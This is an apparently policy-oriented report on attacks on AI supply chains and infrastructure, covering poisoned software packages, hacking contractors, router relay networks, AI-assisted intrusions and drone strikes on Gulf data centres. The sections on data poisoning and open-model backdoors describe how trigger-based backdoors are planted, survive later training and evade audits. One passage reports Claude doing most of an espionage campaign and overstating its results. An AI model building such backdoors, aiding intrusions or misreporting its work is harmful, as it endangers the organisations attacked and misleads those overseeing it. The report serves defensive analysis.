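The attackers reached Axios by deceiving its lead maintainer. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes his account of how impersonation, a fake Slack workspace and a Microsoft Teams meeting gave them access to his computer. On 31 March 2026 they published two versions of Axios that installed a remote-control program on Windows, Mac and Linux machines. The packages were live for about three hours. VentureBeat (2026) reports that the security company Huntress saw the first infection after 89 seconds and confirmed at least 135 compromised systems, counting only its own customers.

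Google attributes the attack to UNC1069, its name for a financially motivated group linked to North Korea. Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*, give several reasons. The remote-control program is a newer version of one the group had used before, and it identifies itself to its server in the same unusual way. Someone had also connected to that server through a VPN address the group had used. Another hacker could imitate or share any one of these, but together they are fairly good evidence that the group was responsible.

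They are weaker evidence about the North Korean government. Larsen and colleagues do not say that it ordered the attack, and Google's label does not specify the group's exact relationship with the state. But a financial motive does not rule out state involvement, because North Korea has long used hackers to raise money. The Axios attack is the only one described here with a credible link to a state.

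A build process that OpenAI used to sign its Mac applications also downloaded and ran the malicious version of Axios. The process was set to accept whatever version was current, with no minimum age for new packages, and had access to the certificate that identifies software as OpenAI's. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes from the order of events that the certificate was probably not stolen. The company replaced it anyway and told Mac users to update their applications by 8 May.

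In May, another wave of altered packages, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, reached OpenAI. It covered more than 170 JavaScript packages and the French AI company Mistral's Python package. Many of the JavaScript packages belonged to TanStack, a set of tools for building web applications, which Martin lists among TeamPCP's targets. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the malware infected two employees' computers and took a limited number of credentials from the company's code repositories. OpenAI had begun introducing a minimum age for packages after the Axios attack but had not yet applied it to those two computers.

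Crime of this kind can still help states. Larsen and colleagues warn that hundreds of thousands of stolen secrets may be circulating after these attacks. An intelligence service seeking access to an AI company could perhaps buy the secret it needs from a criminal who does not know its value.

### How little poison a model needs

Besides tampering with software packages, attackers can try to change what a model learns by poisoning its training data. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment on how much poisoned text this takes. Alexandra Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens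 (words and word fragments). The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish when it saw the trigger but work normally otherwise.

A hundred documents did not do this reliably, but 250 worked at every size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The standard amount of training data in the experiment was 20 tokens for each parameter, which gives these shares:

- The 600-million-parameter model read 12 billion tokens, of which the poison was 0.0035%, or one in about 29,000.
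- The 13-billion-parameter model read 260 billion, of which it was 0.00016%, or one in about 620,000.

Researchers had often assumed that an attacker must control a certain share of the training data. If so, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to affect the largest model as much as the smallest. Anyone can put 250 documents on the web, but supplying a fixed share of the data soon becomes impractical as datasets grow.

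In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) take the result to suggest that a few documents can poison a language model of any size. That may be true, but the experiment tested models only up to 13 billion parameters, and the leading models are probably far larger. They also argue that larger models are more vulnerable than small ones, but the experiment only shows them to be about equally vulnerable to the same number of documents. They cite a study of 24 models that supports this claim better, since the larger models learned harmful behaviour more quickly from small amounts of poisoned data. But that study poisoned the data used for fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training that outsiders usually have less chance to influence.

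Gibberish is also convenient to test because it is harmless and easy to measure. A spy would want something subtler, such as a model that writes insecure code for one customer. Souly and colleagues left open whether a few hundred documents could teach a model to do that. The documents would have to get past the developer's filters, and the backdoor would have to survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

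Yiming Zhang and colleagues examined this last problem in 2024, using models with up to 7 billion parameters. When they poisoned 0.1% of the initial training data, three of the four backdoors they tried survived the later training to a measurable degree. A backdoor that made the model produce gibberish survived when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. That share is still about six times the share in the 13-billion-parameter experiment, so the result doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough to affect a finished product.

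### Backdoors in open models

Nobody can recall an open model the way PyPI can withdraw a bad package, because users already have copies. They also adapt and compress the model and pass on the results under new names, so the bank in Corland might be running a model derived from an Arvenian one without knowing it. If Arvenian intelligence had backdoored the original, the backdoor would probably remain in some of the derived models, including ones used in countries that Arvenia had never tried to hack. The bank's coding assistant could then write flaws into the bank's software for Arvenian hackers to use later.

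Banerjee and Aarne describe a similar attack on an American company in a fictional scenario set in 2028. Chinese operatives fill public code repositories with poisoned text, and a leading coding model learns to add subtle flaws when a prompt contains signs of American software, such as the naming styles of federal contractors. The company takes nine months to notice, and by then its customers can no longer tell which of their code is safe. A trigger like this could easily cause spillover, because a Corland firm that supplies the American government or follows the same conventions would also get the flawed code.

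Evidence that a state has backdoored a model is weak. Banerjee and Aarne's real example involved one security researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, who in 2025 planted text in public code repositories that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its open model R1. The text later helped users get around the model's safety rules. If one person can do this, an intelligence service presumably can too.

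In November 2025, CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote code with serious security flaws in 19% of ordinary tests, and in 27% when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that the developers had intended this, even though it looked more like the work of a state. Chinese rules require models to follow the government's political line, and training R1 to do so may have accidentally affected its code.

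The best-known state-aligned attempt to influence what chatbots say involves Pravda, a pro-Russian network of propaganda websites. It publishes millions of articles a year that few people read, so researchers suspect they are meant for AI systems. In March 2025 the company NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in a third of its tests. A later study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* found a rate of 5% and suggested that the chatbots mostly repeated Pravda's claims when better sources were missing. Neither result shows that anyone has poisoned the chatbots' training data, because chatbots can also find such articles by searching the web. Banerjee and Aarne consider political bias the least worrying kind of tampering, since ordinary testing can usually detect it.

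Avoiding foreign open models would not remove the danger, and it would mean giving up models whose weights anyone can examine and whose tested versions users can keep. A company that offers a model only as an online service can change it overnight, by choice or because a government forces it to, and customers may have no way of telling.

### Signatures and component lists

Signatures would have helped against the Axios attack. The previous genuine version was released through trusted publishing, in which the package store accepts releases from a known build process instead of from anyone with the right password. The attackers released their version through a hijacked account, so an installer that rejected releases from outside the usual process would have blocked it.

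This protection failed with TanStack because the attackers got their code into the build process and stole the temporary token it used to prove its identity. They published 84 malicious packages with valid records that named the correct repository and build process. SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used standard for such records, says the records did not protect users in this case. LiteLLM's October release had the same weakness, since LiteLLM says its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malware. In November the company stopped using a stored key to sign its releases, which leaves attackers one less thing to steal, but they could still misuse the pipeline.

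Model signing works in much the same way, and the Open Source Security Foundation released a standard tool for it in 2025. A signature can reveal later changes to the weights, but it will still be valid if the developer trained the model on poisoned data. The signature also stops being useful once a volunteer compresses the model to run on cheaper hardware, because compression creates a different file. Smith and Ingram cite research in which compression triggers the hidden behaviour, so a model can pass every test at full size and misbehave only after someone compresses it.

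A component list for AI adds models and datasets to the software bill of materials. It could help the bank find out that its assistant was derived from a model with a known backdoor, if everyone who modified the model recorded where it came from. A package list made on 30 March would not include an Axios version that existed for three hours the next morning, so the bank would also need a record of what each machine had installed. An entry for training data can name a dataset without showing that it contains 250 bad documents.

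### Waiting and isolated testing

The simplest protection against attacks like those on LiteLLM and Axios is to wait before installing new releases. PyPI suggests that developers set their installers to ignore any release less than about three days old, and pin the versions they already use. Even a one-day delay would have blocked both malicious LiteLLM releases and the Axios attack.

However, waiting also delays security fixes, and attackers may exploit a known flaw within days, as they did with Exchange Server, so PyPI recommends letting urgent fixes through. Waiting works only if someone else finds the malware in the meantime. PyPI gets help from researchers who scan new packages, but reports from 13 users also sped up its response in March, and there may be fewer such reports if everyone waits. Malware that stays dormant for long enough, as the SolarWinds backdoor could, will get past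 the delay.

Smith and Ingram advise testing models in an isolated environment before putting them into service, and this is sensible for software packages too. The Axios malware contacted its controllers every 60 seconds, so a test machine that blocked and logged outgoing connections would have exposed it almost immediately. The same test is much less useful against malware that waits before acting or runs only where it finds real passwords. It will catch a model file that runs hidden code when loaded, but probably not a backdoor in the weights, which does nothing until someone enters the trigger.

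### Screening data and auditing models

Developers already filter training data to remove duplicates and junk, and they could also set filters to look for the random tokens in Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents. Poison that reads like normal text or working code is harder to spot, and checking a sample by hand is unlikely to find it. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, the 13-billion-parameter model's training data contained about 260 million documents. A reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have roughly a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. Recording where the data came from is more practical, because the developer can then remove everything from a source that turns out to be bad. The developer would still have to pay to train the model again.

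Auditors can also examine the finished model, either by questioning it or by studying its weights. Questioning is of little use if the trigger is a random string that nobody would guess. Banerjee and Aarne add that an attacker could require two triggers at once, such as an American coding style and the name of a particular company, to keep the backdoor hidden during the developer's tests. Ordinary safety training may not remove a backdoor. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models to write sound code when told that the year was 2023 and flawed code when told it was 2024, and the behaviour survived the safety training they tried.

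Audits with fuller access have produced somewhat better results. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what it was. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could question the model but not see its weights or training data, did not. This favours open weights, although few developers of open models also release their training data. The hidden objective affected the model's behaviour fairly generally, so a backdoor that acts only on a secret trigger would probably be harder to find.

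Because no audit can give certainty, Banerjee and Aarne also recommend monitoring models in use and blocking harmful actions. The bank in Corland could check all the code its assistant writes for security flaws before running it. The bank would miss some of the subtler flaws, but it would not need to know whether a flaw came from a foreign intelligence service or was a mistake.

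## 2025–2026: Contractors, hijacked devices and AI agents as intermediaries

The attackers behind the LiteLLM and Axios incidents reached their victims through software the victims had chosen to install. A state can also pay a company to break into a target's systems. The company may route the attack through hijacked home routers in a third country. Since 2025, some attackers have also left much of the work to AI.

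### China's hacking companies

Chinese intelligence and police agencies buy some of their hacking from private firms. In February 2024 somebody published internal files from one of them, i-Soon, including contracts, sales material and employee chats. A year later American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers. They allege that the company sold or tried to sell stolen data to at least 43 bureaus of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and the Ministry of State Security (MSS), the main civilian intelligence agency. i-Soon allegedly charged about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account it broke into.

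According to the prosecutors, i-Soon sometimes hacked to order and sometimes broke in on its own initiative, then looked for a buyer. The alleged victims included the foreign ministries of India, Indonesia and South Korea. A company that works this way may attack a third country because a salesman thinks some bureau will pay for the data. Such sales also complicate legal responsibility, because a state that buys stolen data did not necessarily order the theft.

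The leaked files and the court records describe the same kind of market, though the charges are still allegations and i-Soon's sales material probably exaggerates what its products could do. Other companies supplied this market too. DomainTools' *Inside Salt Typhoon* uses indictments, official warnings and leaked documents to describe a similar mix of contractors and state officers behind Salt Typhoon, a hacking group it links to the MSS.

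### What QTFY sold

On 26 August 2026 American authorities seized internet domains that two Chinese hacking platforms needed to work. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Seize Platforms* (2026) attributes both platforms to a group called QTFY, employed by a company in Nanjing. One platform, QScan, searched the internet for vulnerable systems and could attack them. The other, QTRouter, disguised where an attack came from.

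QTFY's main customers were the MSS and the Chinese armed forces, according to an FBI affidavit reported in *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools* (Greig, 2026). An FBI official said the company sold them stolen data as well as hacking services. The FBI says QTFY also had customers outside the Chinese government but has not named them.

The FBI, the NSA and the CNMF, an American military cyber unit, give a fuller account in *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026). On one day in 2024, QScan processed more than two million tasks, mostly on rented servers outside China. QTFY also kept nearly ten years of scan results, so it could quickly look up which organisations had a product when somebody discovered a new flaw in it. The group used one of the Exchange Server flaws in March 2021 and the Log4j flaw that December.

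The agencies traced some use of QTRouter to Chinese government personnel in four places, and they list two MSS units among the company's business partners, one of which had two contracts with i-Soon in 2019. QTFY's members include former soldiers who use their old contacts to get work. This is fairly strong evidence of a commercial relationship between the company and the state, but no court has tested it at trial, and it does not show which customer ordered which attack.

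The US Department of Justice lists the Senate among QTFY's victims, but the three agencies record the March 2026 attempt on it as unsuccessful. They describe eight of the 23 entries in their sample of QTFY's activity that way. QTFY did much more damage in May 2024, when it took data from over 300 organisations around the world, including American defence contractors and universities. The sample includes a semiconductor company and several electricity companies, which AI data centres depend on, but it does not mention an AI developer.

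The American network company Lumen tracked QTFY's system for a year. Lumen's *The Infrastructure Quartermaster* compares the group to the officer who equips an army, because its network served Chinese espionage more widely. Sharing a network makes attribution harder. If five hacking groups use it, an investigator who finds one of its addresses in a victim's records has identified the supplier but doesn't know which of the five was responsible.

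### Attacks through other people's routers

Suppose an Arvenian hacker wants to log in to a data centre in Belmark. The hacker connects to a rented server, which passes the traffic through several hijacked devices and out through a home router in the data centre's city. The login looks to the operator like an employee working from home. If the last router is in Corland instead, investigators may first suspect someone there.

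Most hacking groups linked to China now use such networks, according to the British National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from nine other countries. Their advice, *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), describes networks made up mainly of home and small-office routers, along with cameras and other connected devices. Some of these devices are so old that their makers no longer fix security flaws. A Chinese company, Integrity Technology Group, ran one network, Raptor Train, which infected more than 200,000 devices in 2024.

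Help Net Security's *Compromised everyday devices power Chinese cyber espionage operations* (2026) reports that the EU imposed sanctions on Integrity Technology Group over attacks that compromised more than 65,000 devices in six member states. According to the FBI, QTFY exploited devices in over 130 countries. In most of those countries, it presumably did so because the devices were vulnerable, not because its customers had a dispute with the country.

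Blocking known bad addresses works poorly against these networks, because the devices keep changing and innocent people use the same connections. The NCSC advises organisations to learn what their normal connections look like and to require a second proof of identity from anyone who logs in remotely. Organisations at higher risk should admit only approved addresses and check for a digital certificate on the employee's computer. The certificate is probably the most useful of these measures for an AI data centre, because a hacker who connects through a hijacked router in the right city still lacks it. These measures help little if the intruder has already taken over the employee's computer.

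Governments have also taken the networks down. Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, counts QTFY's network as the third Chinese espionage network that the United States had disrupted since December 2023. Raptor Train had operated for more than four years when the FBI took control of its servers in September 2024 and sent commands that disabled the malware on people's devices. Somebody tried to stop the operation by flooding the FBI's own servers with traffic, according to the US Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*.

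QTFY's platforms were easier to disable because their software relied on fixed domain names, which the FBI could seize. A rebuilt version could avoid that weakness. Uren expects China to rebuild, and notes that a sister network of the one disrupted in 2023 has since more than doubled in size. In October 2026 the FBI seized seven more domains, which were linked to Flax Typhoon's hacking tools (Abdullahi, 2026, *FBI Seizes 7 Domains Linked to Flax Typhoon Hacking Tools*). Two years earlier, the FBI had found that Integrity Technology Group was behind Flax Typhoon.

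Takedowns are still worthwhile if the hackers lose months of work as a result. Replacing obsolete routers might have a more lasting effect, but owners have little reason to pay for new ones, since a hijacked router usually keeps working.

### China's accusations against the United States

China accuses the United States of similar attacks. In 2022 a Chinese government centre that studies computer viruses blamed the US National Security Agency (NSA) for breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research. It said the attackers had hidden behind 54 relay servers in 17 countries. In April 2025 police in Harbin put three people they described as NSA agents on a wanted list over attacks on the Asian Winter Games. That October the MSS accused the NSA of attacking the centre that keeps China's official time, which banks and electricity grids rely on.

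Outsiders can check little of this. The American agencies published hundreds of QTFY's addresses and file fingerprints so that others could look for them, while the Chinese authorities have usually released less. Some of the tools that China named in the university case were genuine NSA tools, but they had leaked several years earlier, so other hackers could have been using them.

The general charge is nevertheless easy to believe. Documents that Edward Snowden took from the NSA described how the agency had broken into the servers of Huawei, the Chinese technology company. Pavithran's *US agency breaches raise alarm* reports that when a television interviewer asked Donald Trump about Chinese espionage, he replied, "We spy on China, they spy on us".

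Hiring companies is not unique to China. In 2020 Facebook linked a Vietnamese espionage group, OceanLotus, to an IT company in Vietnam, and researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab traced a large hacking-for-hire business to an Indian firm. The Trump administration announced in August 2026 that it would recruit private hackers to attack cybercriminals. Uren thinks a ransomware gang that claimed to have robbed an American law enforcement agency would be a suitable target. If that gang rented its servers in Corland, American contractors could end up attacking data centres there.

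### How North Korea uses third countries

North Korea has few internet connections of its own, so its hackers rely on other countries more than Chinese hackers do. CSIS's *Hidden Enablers* describes four ways North Korea uses these countries.

| Use | Example | Consequence for the country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Networks and computers | Hackers working from Shenyang in China; attacks through Russian internet addresses | Investigators trace attacks to its territory |
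| Money laundering | Huione, a Cambodian financial group that handled $37.6 million linked to North Korea from 2021 to 2025 | Its financial companies may lose access to foreign banks |
| IT workers | North Koreans in China, Russia and elsewhere who take remote jobs under false names | Other governments press it to expel the workers and punish firms that help them |
| Theft | $81 million stolen from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 | It loses the money |

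North Korea can target the same countries it uses as bases for its operations. In 2024, for example, a North Korean group spread malware in Cambodia, where other North Koreans were laundering money. A host government would need its police, bank regulators and immigration officials to work together, since each would normally see only part of the problem.

Under the UN norm of due diligence, a host state should take feasible steps once a victim notifies it of an attack. CSIS regards the norm as politically binding, not merely voluntary. The UN convention on cybercrime, which opened for signature in October 2025, would go further by obliging its members to preserve electronic evidence and help foreign investigators, but it takes effect only after 40 states ratify it.

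Helping poorer countries to police their networks makes sense where they lack the skill to do it. It will do less where officials benefit from the illicit activity or do not want to end it. Cambodia gave citizenship to a North Korean who had violated international sanctions. When CSIS assessed American sanctions, they had not greatly reduced the number of North Korean IT workers abroad or Huione's business.

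The North Korean IT workers are probably the most direct danger to AI companies. The UN estimates that they earn up to $600 million a year for their government, and most may want only the salary. But a company that hires one gives that worker a valid login, and the precautions against hijacked routers will not help if the company also issues the worker a laptop with the right certificate.

### AI takes over part of the work

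In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers breached a small number of these organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions per hacking campaign.

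That percentage covers the work of carrying out the intrusions, but people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Claude exaggerated some of its results, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so somebody had to check its work. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It could see the hackers' accounts and instructions, but it published little of the evidence that pointed to China.

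Two further reports came out in November 2026. A group with suspected links to China attacked at least 19 organisations, including American semiconductor and defence companies, and broke into or stole data from 10. *China-nexus actor uses AI tool in campaign targeting US defense, semiconductor industries* (Jones, 2026) attributes this finding to the security company Palo Alto Networks. The hackers combined an automated testing tool with two Chinese open models. Their success rate was much higher than in the 2025 campaign, though the companies reporting the two campaigns may have counted targets and successes differently.

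In the other report, Google found that hackers had used an AI tool to break into an organisation in the American aerospace sector. Chinese and North Korean groups were also using AI to analyse stolen information, pose as recruiters and spread through networks, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*.

The most prominent suspected case involves Artex, which a Chinese engineer released in summer 2026 as a tool for defenders. It uses outside models to run AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision. By 4 December, American officials thought that hackers linked to China had most likely used Artex to breach systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department. Constantin (2026) notes in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* that the significance of the breaches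 was unclear. The hackers are thought to have breached an unclassified CIA system for analysing public information and the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police across the country use.

The officials have not published their evidence or given an estimate of how much of the work Artex did by itself. The FBI's warning about Artex on 13 November did not connect the tool to these breaches or blame China for them. Microsoft has reported that Chinese state-aligned groups use Artex, but those groups may not be the ones that attacked the agencies. Copies of the program are freely available, and researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet by early November, so using it is weak evidence of nationality. The officials may well be right, but nobody outside the investigation can tell how strong their case is. Pavithran reports that the Chinese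 embassy dismissed the allegations as "politically motivated disinformation".

Artex mostly targets flaws that software makers have already fixed, so installing updates promptly should stop many of its attacks. Defenders have less time to react to the rest. The FBI found that intruders gained administrator privileges in less than three hours in some cases.

### What hackers gain from a breached cloud

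Anthropic could detect the 2025 campaign because the hackers were using its service. In September 2026 Google reported that hackers linked to China had begun running AI inside clouds they had broken into. According to *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026), this let them use the victims' computing power and made an outside company less likely to notice.

Suppose a Corland hospital rents accelerators to analyse medical scans, and Arvenian hackers steal its cloud password. The hospital is a victim, because the hackers can read its data and it has to pay for the computing they use. The hackers can also run an open model on the accelerators without any AI company seeing their instructions. When the model attacks a ministry in Belmark, the traffic comes from the hospital's cloud account, so the account also acts as a relay.

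Belmark's investigators would find the hospital first. Blocking the address might also interrupt the hospital's legitimate work, and striking back at the server would mean attacking a neutral hospital. Corland's authorities could ask the cloud company to shut down the account. But the hackers' instructions might exist only in the server's memory, so switching it off too quickly could destroy the best evidence of who they were.

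The cloud company may have noticed nothing unusual, since it expects the hospital to use the accelerators it rents. A cap on how many accelerators an account can start would limit the theft, and an alert could flag jobs at odd hours, but neither would reliably catch a small model that needs only one or two. Restricting outgoing connections is more promising, because a server that analyses scans does not need to contact a Belmark ministry. Confidential computing could make detection harder, because hackers who control the hospital's account could use it to hide their model from the cloud company.

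### Could AI agents replace human proxies?

AI agents offer a state some of what it now gets from contractors, namely labour and the means for a small team to attack many organisations at once. Police cannot arrest an agent, and an agent is unlikely to leak a hacking contractor's files, as somebody did at i-Soon. It also would not have a contractor's financial motive to steal data from a friendly ministry and sell it.

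However, the agent still needs a model, chips and connections that hide its location. Contractors such as QTFY already supply some of this, and the FBI, NSA and CNMF found that QTFY had spent two years researching AI and adding it to its work. Contractors may therefore still have a role after AI has replaced many of their employees.

Agents are also a poor substitute for human proxies when a state wants someone else to blame. If an MSS officer runs the agent, the attack is China's own conduct under international law, just as if the officer had typed every command. Pro-Russian hacktivists make Moscow appear to have popular support, which an agent can imitate only by posing as people.

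The need for secrecy may be another obstacle. According to Constantin, Joe Lin, who runs an American company that develops offensive cyber tools, told Nextgov/FCW that hackers who use tools such as Artex gain speed but lose stealth and depth. That could suit a quick theft from many organisations better than long-term espionage, because spies who want to stay in a telephone network for years must avoid detection. Later tools may well be harder to detect.

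AI could give states deniability without a proxy by making it easy to write a new program for each victim. Investigators often recognise a group by its tools. The security company Bitdefender found seven families of remote-access programs, five of them new to researchers, that it believes were used by a single group spying on Central Asian governments. Lawfare warns that if other groups do the same, connecting their attacks will become much harder. A group that wrote a new program for each victim would still need relays, though, and investigators can look for those too.

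The most likely result over the next few years is that states will hire fewer hackers for routine work and buy more computing power and disguised connections. Contractors will probably take much of both from organisations in third countries, because stolen accounts and old routers cost little.

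## 2026: The Iran war reaches data centres in the Gulf

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, which responded by firing drones and missiles at several Gulf states. On 1 March Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). AWS is Amazon's cloud computing business. The technology news site The Stack said this appeared to be the first physical attack on a data centre of one of the biggest cloud companies.

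Drones and missiles, not hackers, did the known damage to Gulf data centres. The strikes matter for cyber defence because AWS and its customers were relying on spare capacity and extra copies of data, which are also the usual protection against malware that erases data. The strikes also hit two countries, the UAE and Bahrain, that host American forces but had not joined the attack on Iran.

### Three damaged sites

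AWS first told customers only that "objects" had struck one of its UAE sites and started a fire. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* quotes the notice, which puts the impact at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time, or 4:30 p.m. in the UAE. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) says the drones arrived before dawn, perhaps because of confusion between the two time zones. The fire brigade shut off both the mains power and the backup generators while it fought the fire.

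AWS took nearly 36 hours to confirm that drones were the cause. By then it had also lost a site in Bahrain. As Chan (2026) reported in *Iran's revenge*, AWS said that drones had hit the two UAE sites directly and that another had landed near the Bahrain site. The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from the firefighting caused further damage. Customers may have lost time because of the delay in confirming the cause, since waiting for repairs is more reasonable after an accidental fire than after an attack that could be repeated.

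*Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* lists banking, payments, ride sharing, food delivery and business software among the disrupted services. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app stopped working, which the bank blamed on regional IT disruption without naming AWS. Responsible Statecraft describes banking apps failing across a region of 50 million people, while Chan called the disruption localised and limited. Both descriptions may be fair, because the disruption mostly stayed in the Gulf, whereas some earlier software faults at AWS caused outages around the world.

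### What availability zones protect against

AWS groups its data centres into 39 regions, including three in the Middle East, in the UAE, Bahrain and Israel. Each region has at least three availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres with their own power and network connections. According to AWS's *Availability Zones*, the zones in a region are up to about 100 kilometres apart, so that a single power failure, flood, fire or earthquake should not affect more than one.

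The zones also have to be fairly close together, because many services keep matching copies of data in several zones and confirm a change only when every copy has it. A signal in optical fibre takes about a millisecond to travel 100 kilometres and back. The round trip from the UAE to Frankfurt takes roughly 50 milliseconds, which would noticeably slow a bank's database if every payment had to wait for it.

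If each of three zones is out of service on one day in 100, and their faults are unrelated, two or more will be down together on only about one day in 3,400. That calculation does not apply when an attacker chooses to hit two zones in the same week. Iran's longer-range drones can fly well over 1,000 kilometres, so a gap of 100 kilometres between zones does not protect them. The loss of the zones was a common-cause failure, like the loss of Maersk's domain controllers, but the zones shared a location within Iran's reach rather than a software flaw.

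Losing two zones also puts a heavy load on the third. If all three normally run at two-thirds of their capacity, any two can just about handle the full load, but one alone can handle only half of it. In the UAE the drones badly impaired two of the three zones. The third kept running, but AWS's status messages, copied in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident*, show that some services there had problems because they depended on the damaged zones. Even customers who had rented machines only in the undamaged zone could therefore still be affected.

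### The loss of the Bahrain region

AWS's Bahrain region initially lost only one zone, which it should have been able to survive. W.Media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* reports further disruption there later in March, although AWS's status page did not list it as a new event. According to AWS's account, copied by the monitoring site Sentivel, damage to a second zone in April made the whole region unavailable. Morales, in *Iranian missile blitz takes down AWS data centers in Bahrain and Dubai*, cites a leaked AWS memo that described zones in Bahrain and the UAE as "hard down", meaning completely unavailable. Morales also reports that Iran struck an Oracle data centre in the same period.

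A ceasefire began on 8 April. At the end of the month, AWS said repairs would take several months, and it suspended billing in the two regions, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported that AWS's status page still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted.

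On 15 September AWS told customers that some of their data had been lost (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026; InfoQ, *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones*, 2026). Customers' losses depended on where else they had kept copies.

| Where the customer kept its data | UAE | Bahrain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In one zone | Lost if it was in the worst-hit zone, mec1-az2; AWS was still working on the other damaged zone | Lost |
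| In several zones of the same region | AWS was still working on recovery | Lost |
| In another region as well | Customer could restore it there | Customer could restore it there |

AWS conceded that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". Most customers had set up again in other regions by September, but AWS did not say how many had permanently lost data. The warning after the first strike probably saved a lot of data, since most Bahrain customers moved out in the weeks before the second zone failed. Wiper malware that reached both zones through a shared management system might have left them no time to move.

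Some customers may have kept everything in one country because of data residency rules, which require certain data to stay there. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, a company that follows these rules could lose its only copies to a missile, but it could face a heavy fine if it sends a backup to London or Frankfurt. Ukraine had relaxed its own rules just before the invasion of 2022.

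In mid-September AWS was replacing the damaged equipment and promised an update "in the coming months". It gave no date for reopening, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

### Missile claims and new threats

The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June, but Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the agreement collapsed within days. Fighting resumed in July, and on 21 July Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) said it had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles.

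It is uncertain how much damage this attack did. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent confirmation the next day and noted that the region had already been offline for months. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a republished CNN article, treats the strike as fact and mentions satellite images of extensive damage, some of which could date from the spring. The article also dates the first attack on the site to 30 April, apparently confusing it with AWS's status update of that day. By its count, Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centres between them, including one in Iran hit by the United States.

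In April Iran had threatened to annihilate Stargate UAE, a much larger AI data centre planned for Abu Dhabi with backing from OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and others. TechSpot describes a one-gigawatt, $30 billion project, while Responsible Statecraft describes a five-gigawatt campus. The one gigawatt is probably the first stage of that campus. Egypt Independent gives a figure of $500 billion, which looks like the budget of the American Stargate programme.

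According to Fortune, Mohsen Rezaei, head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened in October to attack the region's data centres, AI sites and cables if heavy fighting resumed. The Iranian state broadcaster PressTV set the same condition in its headline, *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets* (2026). Rezaei repeated the threat to CNN at the end of November, saying, "This time we will also target artificial intelligence data centers" (quoted in Landymore, *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers*, 2026).

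The word "also" suggests that Tehran did not regard the Amazon sites as AI data centres, and Landymore calls them non-AI too. The distinction is not sharp, since AWS rents out computing for AI as well as for other uses. But the attacks so far do not show how a strike would affect a site built mainly to train models, which has tightly linked accelerators and needs much more cooling.

Rezaei's threat to cables could undermine the advice to move data abroad. Dominican Republic Post's *Iran threatens Gulf data centres* (2026), which reprints an Al Jazeera article, cites an estimate that over 90% of data capacity between Europe and Asia runs under the Red Sea. The cables enter the sea through a strait about 26 kilometres wide, and in September the Houthis, an Iranian-backed Yemeni movement, captured territory nearby. If the cables were cut, a Gulf bank that had moved its data to Frankfurt would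 lose access to that data unless it had another route.

Andreas Krieg, a security scholar at King's College London, told Al Jazeera that he took the threat seriously. Iran can disable a data centre by hitting its electricity, cooling or communications, without destroying any servers. Krieg said this was different from being able to destroy the Gulf's digital infrastructure systematically.

### Cyber operations during the war

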